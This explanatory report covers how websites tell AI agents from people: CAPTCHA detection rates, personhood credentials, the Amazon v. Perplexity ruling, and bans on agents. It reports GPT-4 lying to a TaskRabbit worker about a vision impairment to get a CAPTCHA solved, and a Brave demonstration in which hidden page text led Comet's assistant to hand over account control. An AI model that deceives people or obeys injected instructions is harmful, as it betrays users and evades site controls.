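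Commercial systems vary in how much of this behaviour they detect. Roundtable reports that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's Operator agent. Its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* also found significant differences among five invisible systems, including Roundtable's own. Rmus and two of her co-authors were working at Roundtable when they wrote up the test of Google's image puzzles, so the evidence for behavioural detection comes disproportionately from people who sell it.

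### How many flagged visitors are people?

As with cheating at chess, even an accurate detector can flag many innocent people when agents are rare. Suppose a site receives a million visits, 20,000 (2%) of them by agents. A detector that catches 90% of the agents' visits flags 18,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 visits by people, it adds 9,800 false positives, so people make about 35% of the visits it flags.

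The result changes greatly with the share of agents, even if the detector stays the same:

| Share of visits by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | People among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 85% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 4% |

Nobody knows what share of all web traffic comes from AI agents. Agent traffic grew very fast in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of all AI-driven traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of a report by the security firm Human Security. As with poker bots, these figures leave out whatever goes undetected, because detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026). A site therefore cannot use these figures to work out its own false-alarm rate.

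The harm from a false positive depends on what the site does next. Many sites give a flagged visitor a puzzle instead of blocking the visit. Suppose that the people and agents flagged in the 2% example each get one puzzle, and pass at the best rates in the September study (94.1% for people and 71.7% for AI). Most of the people flagged by mistake would get in, though about 580 would fail and lose access. But about 12,900 of the 18,000 flagged agents would also pass. Together with the 2,000 agents that the detector missed, roughly three-quarters of all the agents would get in.

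### The burden on people

Tests take time from people who pass them. In 2021 the web security company Cloudflare estimated that people spend about 500 years a day on CAPTCHAs. It assumed that each of 4.6 billion internet users meets one every ten days and needs 32 seconds to solve it, which comes to 460 million puzzles and about 470 years a day. The ten-day interval is a guess and Cloudflare has promoted alternatives to CAPTCHAs, but even a tenth of that total would be about 47 years of unpaid work a day.

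Blind people cannot solve picture puzzles, and those who are also deaf cannot use the usual alternative, a recording of distorted speech, so some people cannot pass at all. In a study of more than 150 blind and sighted people, Bigham and Cavender (2009) found that audio CAPTCHAs were harder and slower than visual ones for both groups. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so providers cannot make the audio version much easier for people without making it trivial for software.

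The newest puzzles may be even harder for disabled users. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can burden these users disproportionately, and suggest alternative formats. But to block AI, their puzzles use shadows, reflections, shapes that appear only in motion, and pieces that the visitor must drag into place. Many of these would be hard to turn into sound, and a person with a tremor may fail the dragging tasks.

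Invisible scoring spares most visitors a puzzle, but its mistakes can fall disproportionately on a small group. People who navigate with a keyboard and a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud, produce few of the mouse movements that detectors treat as signs of a human. Suppose 2% of people use such software, and a detector wrongly flags 20% of them but only 0.6% of everyone else. Its overall false-positive rate is still about 1%, so a site operator who checks only the average will not notice the problem. Because the rules are secret, the people flagged may never learn why.

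### Raising the price of a pass

Providers reply that a test does not have to be unbeatable. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, says that they reduce the number of attacks by making them slower and more expensive. This is a reasonable defence against abuse that is profitable only in bulk. If a fake account is worth one cent to a spammer, a test that costs two cents to pass makes the account unprofitable even if every attempt succeeds. The same test would not deter a tout who can resell a concert ticket for a $100 profit.

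Liu and colleagues make a similar case for their new puzzles, on which running GPT-5.2 cost about $3,122, or more than $100 for each puzzle it solved. But the cost depends on which model the attacker chooses. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 3.2% of the puzzles, but the full run cost $6.50, or about 40 cents for each success. A site can make low success rates less useful by limiting attempts, though an attacker can spread attempts across many accounts or network addresses.

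Paid human solvers limit the price of passing a test, regardless of how AI develops. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) found services that charged as little as $1 for a thousand solved puzzles. By 2023 most such services covered the main commercial providers, including Google, Arkose Labs and hCaptcha, according to *How Secure is Your Website?* If a person can solve a puzzle in 31 seconds, the labour for one pass costs 2.6 cents at a wage of $3 an hour. A designer can raise that price only by making the puzzle take people longer, which also slows down every honest visitor.

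An AI agent can also have a person take the test for it. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4, with help from researchers, told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA for it. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a test for services that want to admit only AI agents, with a time limit that agents can meet and people cannot, but a person could have an agent take it.

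A CAPTCHA cannot prevent such substitutions because its token shows only that somebody solved the puzzle, not who will use the website afterwards. A personhood credential would work better only if people were less willing to lend it than to spend half a minute solving a CAPTCHA for money.

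## Can proof of being a person take the place of a test?

A personhood credential relies on an earlier check, such as an official examining a passport or a device scanning an eye. The holder shows websites the result instead of taking a test, so the credential, unlike a CAPTCHA, does not weaken as machines get better at puzzles. The credential can limit how many accounts one person opens, but it can't show who or what uses an account afterwards.

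### At most one credential each

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) base their proposal on the claims that AI systems cannot pass as a person offline and cannot break the best cryptography. The cryptography claim holds only as long as no person or machine finds an efficient way to solve the underlying mathematical problems.

The proposal requires an issuer to give each person at most one credential and to try to prevent its transfer or theft. The issuer could be a government, a company or a charity. The proposal also requires that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each website, and that the websites be unable to connect these pseudonyms even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

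Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the credential company World. The paper says it does not endorse World's system or any other.

### Issuing, presenting and cancelling

Suppose Ana applies to an issuer that accepts passports. Her phone generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The issuer checks that nobody has used her passport to enrol before, then adds her public key to its list of valid keys. It records that her passport has been used, but not which key was added for it.

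When Ana joins a forum, her phone has to show that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A toy version uses only remainders after dividing by 23. Ana's private key is 7, and her public key is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ (128). Her phone picks a random number, 5, and sends the forum the remainder of 2⁵ (32), which is 9. The forum replies with a random challenge, 3, and the phone sends back 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The forum then checks that 2²⁶ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder, and both leave 16. The forum cannot work out the 7 from the 26 because the phone keeps the 5 secret. With numbers this small, the forum could try every key, so real systems use far larger ones.

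An impostor without the key could pass only by knowing the challenge in advance, because they could then choose the final answer and work backwards to an opening number that fits. Ana's phone can use the same trick to hide which key is hers, by picking its own challenges for all the other keys on the list and faking those exchanges. The forum sets the total that the challenges must add up to, so the phone cannot choose the challenge for Ana's own key and needs her private key to answer it. The forum knows that at least one exchange is genuine, but not which one. For long lists, designers can use newer proofs that stay short.

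The forum also has to check whether Ana already has an account. Her phone combines her key with the forum's name to compute a number called a nullifier, and proves that it did so correctly. If she tries to join again, her phone produces the same number and the forum rejects her. A dating site would receive a different number, so the two sites cannot match their records. If the forum bans Ana, it can block her nullifier so that she cannot return with the same credential.

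Cancelling a credential is harder, because an issuer that kept no record of Ana's key doesn't know which one to remove when she loses her phone. The issuer could give her a backup code or keep an encrypted record. It could also make every credential expire after a month, for example, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one and how long Ana must wait for a new one. But if replacements are too easy to get, people can sell a credential, report it lost and collect another.

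### How an issuer tells people apart

World identifies people by their irises, whose patterns are distinct to each person. It scans the irises with a device called the Orb and issues a credential called World ID. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that users later confirm who they are with a phone camera and an app that checks them against the encrypted Orb record. Zoom and several financial firms adopted the system in October 2026. Zoom's badge signals that participants are human and that they are who they claim to be, which is more than a personhood credential is meant to reveal.

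World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, when Adler and colleagues described it as the largest system of its kind. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that World's Orbs had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2% of its goal of one billion. A website that accepted only World ID would turn away more than 99% of internet users. InternetUA suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over biometric data, and they also have to visit an Orb in person.

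Regulators have slowed World too. In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority found that World had broken European Union privacy law. *Privacy concerns force Worldcoin to erase iris scan data*, published by CADE, reports that the company had to delete iris data. In November 2025 Thailand ordered the company to delete 1.2 million people's scans. Brazil had already banned the project, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025). Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation* reports that the company paused scanning in Thailand but planned to challenge the order in court.

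Thai investigators concluded that most participants came for the cryptocurrency World offered, and misunderstood the consent they were giving or did not know consent was required. Thailand's Department of Special Investigation announced these findings in *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) as part of a continuing criminal inquiry.

Far more people already have government documents. Many passports contain a chip with data that the government has signed cryptographically, which is harder to fake than a photograph of the document. Developers have built prototypes that turn such documents into private credentials, and Adler and colleagues suggest building on digital driving licences in the same way. A digital wallet can store the credential on a phone. An ordinary digital identity card is not enough, though, because it usually reveals who the holder is. The limit of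 one credential per person also depends on the document. Somebody with two nationalities may have two passports and could enrol twice unless the issuer has another way to notice.

Issuers can also rely on people to vouch for each other. They start with a group of trusted members, and newcomers join when enough members confirm that they are real. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but weak evidence that they enrolled only once, because colleagues and relatives could each vouch for the same person under different names. Issuers can add a biometric check to catch duplicates, but people who chose vouching to avoid biometrics may object.

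### Tokens from sites that already know you

Many websites have useful evidence about their own customers, and Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let one site vouch for a customer at another. Cloudflare announced the project in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, written for Cloudflare by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes a site that knows a customer from logins or purchases and issues a token for the customer's agent to present to other sites.

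Mozilla's *PACT* explains the design in more detail, with examples such as a VPN company whose customers are often blocked because many of them share a network address. The company would act as an "Anchor" and give each subscriber a few tokens called Endorsements. When a subscriber visits an online shop, the browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential from the shop's "Moderator", which manages its limits and will often be the shop itself. The Moderator learns that an Anchor it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

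The credential can contain a hidden counter. Suppose it starts at 50 points and each search on a shop's site uses one. The shop can check that some points remain, deduct one, or add more after a purchase, without seeing the total. A program that sends thousands of searches soon runs out of points.

Hiding the Anchor protects the visitor's privacy, but it means the Moderator has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, in practice one suited to the weakest Anchor it accepts. The Moderator also can't easily tell which Anchor is vouching for abusive visitors. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, from which a site could calculate a score for each Anchor without learning about individuals.

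PACT does not limit each person to one credential. Mozilla says issuers need only know that a customer has something an attacker cannot cheaply copy, such as a subscription or a phone number, although TechSpot describes them as sites with strong knowledge of "personhood". Somebody with five subscriptions might collect Endorsements from all five. Mozilla argues that bots do harm by operating beyond human scale, so a site can limit each visitor's activity without knowing whether the visitor is human. In June the designers still had to work out many details and analyse the system's privacy and security.

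### A person behind the account, but not necessarily at the keyboard

A personhood credential shows that an account has a person behind it, but not that the person is the one using it. Ana could join the forum herself and then let an agent write all her posts, and neither her proof nor her nullifier would change. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a dating site that forbids agents in verified accounts. The site would still have to look for signs of automation, such as an account active at all hours, and would risk flagging real people by mistake.

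They also regard delegation as a benefit, because a site could suspend a person whose agent misbehaves. World is developing a product for this, AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their credentials to AI agents so that a service can confirm that a real person authorised a purchase or booking, according to DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots*. PACT would also let an agent carry its user's credentials. These systems, like identifiers that agents carry themselves, can make a person answer for an agent, but they do not enforce a ban on agents.

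An institution that wants the person to be present could repeat the face or iris check at important moments. This would show that the person was there for the check, but not who made the decisions. A poker site could use credentials to stop one owner from opening hundreds of bot accounts, but a player with a valid credential could still follow a solver's advice.

### Selling and renting credentials

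People can also hand over the credential. In 2023 the Chinese news outlet BlockBeats reported that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for iris data from people in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries, according to Gizmodo. World replied that people were trading verified World IDs, not scans. Biometric Update reported that World had found several hundred cases of fraud, but that BlockBeats had not made clear whether the scans on sale were genuine. The reports are good evidence of demand but give little indication of the market's size.

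Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, worry that poor people may sell their credentials to AIs. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities held by somebody whom others can identify and penalise. A sale would separate the rights from the responsibilities, because the AI would act while the seller took the blame. The Thai findings make this worry more plausible. If payment persuaded people to accept a scan they did not understand, it might also persuade them to sell the credential.

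Adler and colleagues reply that a one-per-person limit discourages people from selling their credentials, since sellers give up their only one and cannot easily get another. But that loss matters most to people who use many services that require a credential, so the limit does least to deter poor people who are rarely online.

Renting out a credential is harder to stop. The holder passes a site's check and then hands the account to someone else's software, much as paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for bots. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this wherever a site lets one credential verify any number of accounts. Expiry dates and repeated checks work against thieves, and against buyers who cannot find the seller again, but a holder who rents one out can return for every check.

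### What the cap still achieves

Even if people can buy and sell credentials, the one-per-person limit makes large numbers of accounts expensive. Suppose a forum accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account for each credential. One person can open at most three accounts, so a spammer who wants 3,000 needs credentials from at least 1,000 people. At $30 each, those credentials would cost $90,000, while paying workers to solve 3,000 CAPTCHAs would cost about $78 at the 2.6 cents each estimated earlier. The spammer would also need another credential to replace each banned account.

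Buyers can reduce this cost by using the same credential on many sites. If 100 sites accept a $30 credential, each account costs 30 cents, which is still more than ten times the price of having a CAPTCHA solved. The $30 figure comes from a few reports in 2023, and the price could be quite different in a larger market.

The cap doesn't limit how many agents use each account, so the forum also needs to limit what each account can do. If each account can post 20 times a day, someone with three accounts can publish at most 60 posts a day, whether a person or a hundred agents write them. Together, the two limits help most against abuse that depends on volume. Adler and colleagues cite a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation that received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments. The limits help much less where one account is enough, as it is for a poker bot that wins steadily.

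### Privacy, power and missing documents

Critics object that the credentials threaten privacy. The cryptography prevents websites from tracking people through their credentials, but an issuer may collect sensitive data before that protection begins. The Thai case concerned such collection. Nusca reports that World's product chief, Tiago Sada, told Fortune, "Everything is open source and auditable." But Adler and colleagues point out that publishing a scanner's designs does not fully establish that people can trust the device in front of them. Websites can also track visitors through their browsers, even with the credentials in place. Adler and colleagues' main reply to the privacy objection is that a credential reveals less than uploading an identity document. This is persuasive when a site would otherwise demand a passport, but less so when it would otherwise ask for no identification.

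A single issuer would have great power over who can take part online. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create them for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues propose audits and several competing issuers, each with its own limit. But each extra issuer weakens the overall limit, as the forum example shows, and large websites could undo the benefit of competition by accepting only one issuer's credentials. PACT lets each site choose its Moderator and each Moderator choose its Anchors, but Mozilla concedes that sites with too little information would choose cautiously, which could create new gatekeepers.

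Around 850 million people have no official identification to show an issuer, according to Adler and colleagues, who also note that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. An issuer could instead accept an iris scan or vouching by existing members, but this helps only people who can reach a scanner or know a member. Adler and colleagues also suggest using credentials for optional features and leaving basic services open to everyone. They add that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, so a credential that is easier to get could admit some people whom websites now exclude. PACT would keep CAPTCHAs and other existing checks for visitors without a suitable Endorsement, so somebody with no subscriptions or long-standing accounts might still have to solve them.

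## Can a website or bank shut out its own customers' agents?

Customers usually have to log in to a shop or bank before they do anything important, so the company knows who they are. It may still object when a customer uses an AI agent to shop or bank. In the United States, a company can forbid agents in its terms and try to block them. But in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the main anti-hacking law probably gives the company no claim against an agent's maker when the agent works inside the customer's own browser.

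### Requests, terms, blocks and lawsuits

The mildest way to refuse an agent is to name it in robots.txt, a website's file of requests to automated visitors. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its file in November 2025: ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, and OAI-SearchBot, which supplies OpenAI's search engine. OpenAI's economists had estimated that its agents help with about 50 million shopping questions a day. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the entries have no legal force. Ordinary web browsers never check the file, and an agent working through one doesn't have to either.

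Terms of service have legal force mainly against the people who agreed to them. A company can cancel an order or close an account if a customer uses a forbidden agent. It may hesitate to do this to someone who was trying to buy something, and it has to catch each customer separately.

A company can also block an agent's requests if it can recognise them. A block works at once, but the agent's maker can often change whatever made the requests recognisable. Suing the maker takes longer, but a court order could stop every copy of the agent. To get one, the company needs a law that makes the maker responsible for what its customers do with the software.

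### Why the agent looks like the customer

Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the AI assistant built into Comet, Perplexity's web browser, to order a 12-pack of paper towels. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers. An AI model there works out the next step, such as typing "paper towels" in the search box, and sends back an instruction. The browser on the customer's computer carries out the instruction and contacts Amazon, as it would if the customer had typed the words. This repeats until the order is complete.

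Everything Amazon receives comes from the customer's computer and network address, including the login cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns to show that the user has signed in. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a technologist who used to work at Mozilla, says an agent that shares all of this information is "basically the user". The AI model does not need to see the password. An agent that runs on its maker's computers is easier to recognise, because many customers' requests arrive from the same few places.

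A browser also sends each site a line of text, called a user-agent string, that states what kind of browser it is. Perplexity declined to use this string to show when the assistant was active, and Comet sends the same string as Google Chrome. Amazon calls this posing as a human customer. Educated Guesswork replies that browsers have long copied each other's strings because some sites withhold features from browsers they do not recognise. Vivaldi and Brave, which share Chrome's underlying code, do much the same. This explains why Comet sends Chrome's string, but not why Perplexity gave Amazon no other sign that the assistant was active. Amazon had made clear that it would use such a sign to block the assistant.

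If agents don't identify themselves, a shop has to judge from behaviour which visitors are agents, and it will block some paying customers by mistake. A shop that wrongly turned away 1% of its human customers could lose about 1% of its sales, which may well be more than the agents were costing it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon first asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store about a year before it sued. Perplexity agreed but began sending agents again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon tried to block Comet's assistant and failed. On 31 October 2025 it sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop. In the letter, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity claimed broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. A few days later Amazon sued in federal court in northern California.

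The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It is a criminal law, but a company can also sue under it if the intrusion causes losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon said it had never authorised Perplexity. Perplexity answered that customers had authorised the assistant to use their accounts. It also argued that it did not access Amazon, just as Apple does not when somebody shops with its Safari browser, as MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports.

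On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which required Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to shop on Amazon for its users while the case was under way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Chesney found the question close but followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power ran a website where people could manage several social media accounts together, and its users had let it into their Facebook accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that Power also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had told it to stop. The court gave the example of somebody who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and goes to the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank may keep that person out even if the friend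 has agreed to the visit. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes Chesney's ruling as extending this principle to AI agents.

The injunction had little practical effect because about a week later the Ninth Circuit suspended it until the appeal was over, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

On 4 August a panel of three judges lifted the injunction altogether. They decided the appeal on the meaning of "access", so they did not have to choose between the customer's permission and Amazon's. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the panel first found that Perplexity's own computers did not communicate with Amazon's, because only the customer's browser contacted Amazon.

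The panel then considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through the assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges took this to mean a person, which in law can include a company. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes this passage and describes the rest of Amazon's CFAA case as unravelling from it. Since the customer was using the tool, the customer accessed Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but this alone did not count as accessing Amazon's computers.

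The panel did not see the earlier Facebook decision as an obstacle, because most of the analysis in that case concerned permission. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that the Facebook court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges feared that, on Amazon's reading, customers themselves might be committing a crime by letting an assistant help them shop. The California statute defines access more broadly, but it still depends on who does the accessing, so Amazon was likely to lose that claim too.

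Amazon also failed to persuade the judges that it would suffer serious harm. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges considered Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. They also expected customers to blame any worsening of the shopping experience on the assistant they had chosen to use. Smith wrote that blocking the assistant would leave consumers with less choice and hold back a "nascent technology" for no good reason.

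The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief on the access question, welcomed the ruling, calling it legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. Amazon's lawyer had made a good argument against this view at the hearing. The agent stops shopping as soon as its connection to Perplexity is cut, so the customer cannot be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's computer. The agent would then work without a connection to Perplexity, and Amazon would object just as much.

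But the same blog post shows a weakness in the court's reasoning. A browser's maker can update it remotely, or send it instructions unrelated to anything the customer asked for, and the requests would still come from the customer's computer. The source of a request is therefore poor evidence of who decided to send it. The options exchanges had a similar problem with the phrase "manual input", which traders could satisfy by pressing one key.

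The ruling may also make agents harder to detect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit. Companies that follow this advice will build agents that work through the customer's browser, and those agents are the hardest for websites to tell from the customer.

### What the court did not decide

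The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and to how Comet's assistant worked on the evidence it had. Ropes & Gray thinks a court could reach a different result if the maker's servers contacted the website directly, or if the agent acted with less direction from its user. For example, if a customer told an agent to keep the kitchen stocked and gave it no further instructions for six months, it would be harder to say that the customer had accessed Amazon each time the agent placed an order. The panel also left open whether a customer's permission is enough, because it did not decide the question of authorisation.

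Websites have a better chance under contract law. In a footnote, the panel wrote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cites the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit on the CFAA, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. To bring the same claim, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had agreed to Amazon's terms. Otherwise, it could try to prove that Perplexity wrongfully led customers to break their own agreements, a claim called tortious interference.

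A website could also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with its property, in this case its servers. It could invoke the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted work. Trademark law might apply if an agent's maker used a shop's name or logo in a way that suggested the shop had approved the agent. The panel did not rule on any of these claims.

If customers are the ones who access the site, the site may be able to sue them. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this problem in comments published with McCarthy's post. He worries that people could accidentally incur serious legal liability if every website sets its own conditions of entry, but he also asks why the law should not support a site's clearly stated wishes. A large retailer is unlikely to sue its customers over a small purchase, since it can close their accounts much more cheaply.

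Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August, according to FindLaw (2026). On 10 September the court left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon returned to the trial court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet works, because the August ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

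### The blocks of autumn 2026

The day before it filed that complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove its store from Muse. Amazon objected that Meta had never told it Muse would visit, that Muse does not identify itself, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Before the block, Meta had said that Muse keeps anything users share in secure storage and cannot see their passwords or payment methods. Amazon could evidently recognise Muse anyway, so agents are not always as hard to spot as Comet was.

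JPMorgan, Charles Schwab and other financial firms also moved to block agents that autumn, as did Delta Air Lines. Yelp, the review site, offered access for a fee instead. Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites from unwanted traffic, changed its default settings for AI visitors in September. Its defaults can have more effect than any one company's ban because many website owners never change them.

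United Airlines' ban followed in November, as Rule 6.J.6 of its contract of carriage. The rule fits the law after the Perplexity ruling because it binds the passenger, regardless of who accessed the website. The airline can also enforce it without suing anyone, by cancelling the ticket and leaving the passenger to challenge the decision.

United still has to find out that an agent made the booking. An assistant in the passenger's own browser can fill in the form with the passenger's name, card and frequent-flyer number, and the booking will look like any other. The airline is most likely to catch agents that identify themselves or run on their makers' servers. A passenger whose agent does neither runs less risk, but may have to explain how the booking was made if the agent makes an expensive mistake.

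### Security, liability and advertising

The main security concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model reads. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser maker, a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden text on the page led the assistant to give an attacker control of the user's Perplexity account and to take email from the user's Gmail. Amazon's complaint cited other reports, including one that Comet had visited the website in an obvious phishing email and asked its user for bank login details, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

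Researchers have no complete defence against these attacks, but the attacks may not be why Amazon sued. Educated Guesswork points out that ordinary browsers also have flaws that attackers could use against Amazon's customers, and that thieves have easier ways to commit fraud, such as using stolen card numbers.

Banks have more reason to worry, because they may have to repay stolen money. Under US rules on electronic payments, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer loses at most $50, and the bank usually bears the rest. But if the customer gave someone the means of access, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Suppose an agent sets out to pay a $200 electricity bill, reads a hidden instruction and sends $2,000 to a thief. The customer may lose the $2,000 if the law treats the agent like a friend who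 has borrowed the customer's card, but the bank may lose $1,950 or more if the law treats it as a tool that the thief hijacked. Until courts or regulators settle this, a bank can avoid the risk by keeping agents out.

In some places the law limits a bank's right to shut out its customers' agents. European Union payment law requires banks to let licensed firms read a customer's account data or start payments if the customer agrees. An agent could get access by working through such a firm, which would have to meet security standards and answer for its mistakes. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a narrower rule on data sharing in 2024, but banks challenged it, and a court halted its enforcement in October 2025 while the agency reconsidered it.

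Retailers have commercial reasons as well. Amazon sells product makers places in its search results, and it earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, though not all of that came from the store. An agent can skip the sponsored products and choose whatever best fits its user's request. SiliconANGLE suggested that this threat to advertising could be the real reason for Amazon's letter to Perplexity. Amazon itself complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, and that Comet doesn't offer customers the chance to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Customers might well miss combined deliveries, but they are less likely to miss the advertisements.

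Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which orders products from other retailers' websites for Amazon customers. Amazon began testing it in April 2025. In early 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. In September 2026 its spokesperson said that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. By that standard, an opt-out is enough only for retailers who know that Amazon has listed them.

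### Letting agents in

Agent makers reply that blocking an agent turns away the customer who sent it. How much this matters depends on the shop. Amazon's customers already have accounts, saved addresses and often a paid membership, so many will return and order by hand. But a customer who asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle may have no particular shop in mind. If a small shop blocks the agent, the agent can buy one elsewhere, and the customer may never learn that the shop had a kettle.

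Several retailers work with agents. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting US users of ChatGPT buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation, and Walmart announced a similar arrangement the next month. The retailers still received the orders and handled delivery. Walmart later reported that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to its website. These deals cover only the agents whose makers have signed them, so a retailer can accept ChatGPT and still block a customer's unknown assistant.

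A website can also charge for access, as Yelp does. This is easier to justify for a site whose main product is information than for a shop, which still makes a sale when an agent buys a kettle. An agent that reads Yelp's reviews and recommends a restaurant may give its user everything the site offers, without the user visiting Yelp or seeing its advertisements.

### The ticket-bot law

Private rules against automated buyers are weak partly because each company has to enforce its own, but Congress has passed a law for event tickets. Resellers were using software to buy the best seats within seconds and charging fans much more for them. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of December 2016 makes it illegal to bypass the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or keep its queue fair. It also bans people from reselling tickets that they know, or should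 know, were obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce it.

Despite its name, the law can be broken without a bot. A person who opens ten accounts by hand to get around a four-ticket limit could violate it, while a fan whose AI agent buys two tickets within the limit, without circumventing any control, might not. Officials therefore have to show that somebody circumvented a control, not that a machine made the purchase. Records of accounts, cards and network addresses can help them show this months later.

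The law went unused for four years. In January 2021 the FTC brought its first cases, against three New York ticket brokers who had bought tens of thousands of tickets with automated software and accounts in false names. The settlements imposed penalties of $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. The agency brought no more cases for over four years, even after the chaotic sale of Taylor Swift tickets in November 2022, when Ticketmaster said that bots had helped overwhelm its website.

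Enforcement picked up after President Trump ordered the FTC in March 2025 to apply the law more rigorously. That August the agency sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker. It alleged that the company had bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The FTC said the company had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert. The company denied using bots, but that would not be a complete defence if the FTC could prove that the company had evaded Ticketmaster's limits, because the law concerns circumvention.

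In September 2025 the FTC and several states also sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits because it collects fees when a ticket first sells and again when a broker resells it on its site. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. The company disputes the allegations. If they are true, the ban was weak partly because Ticketmaster profited from the violations, as a poker site does when it collects rake from bots.

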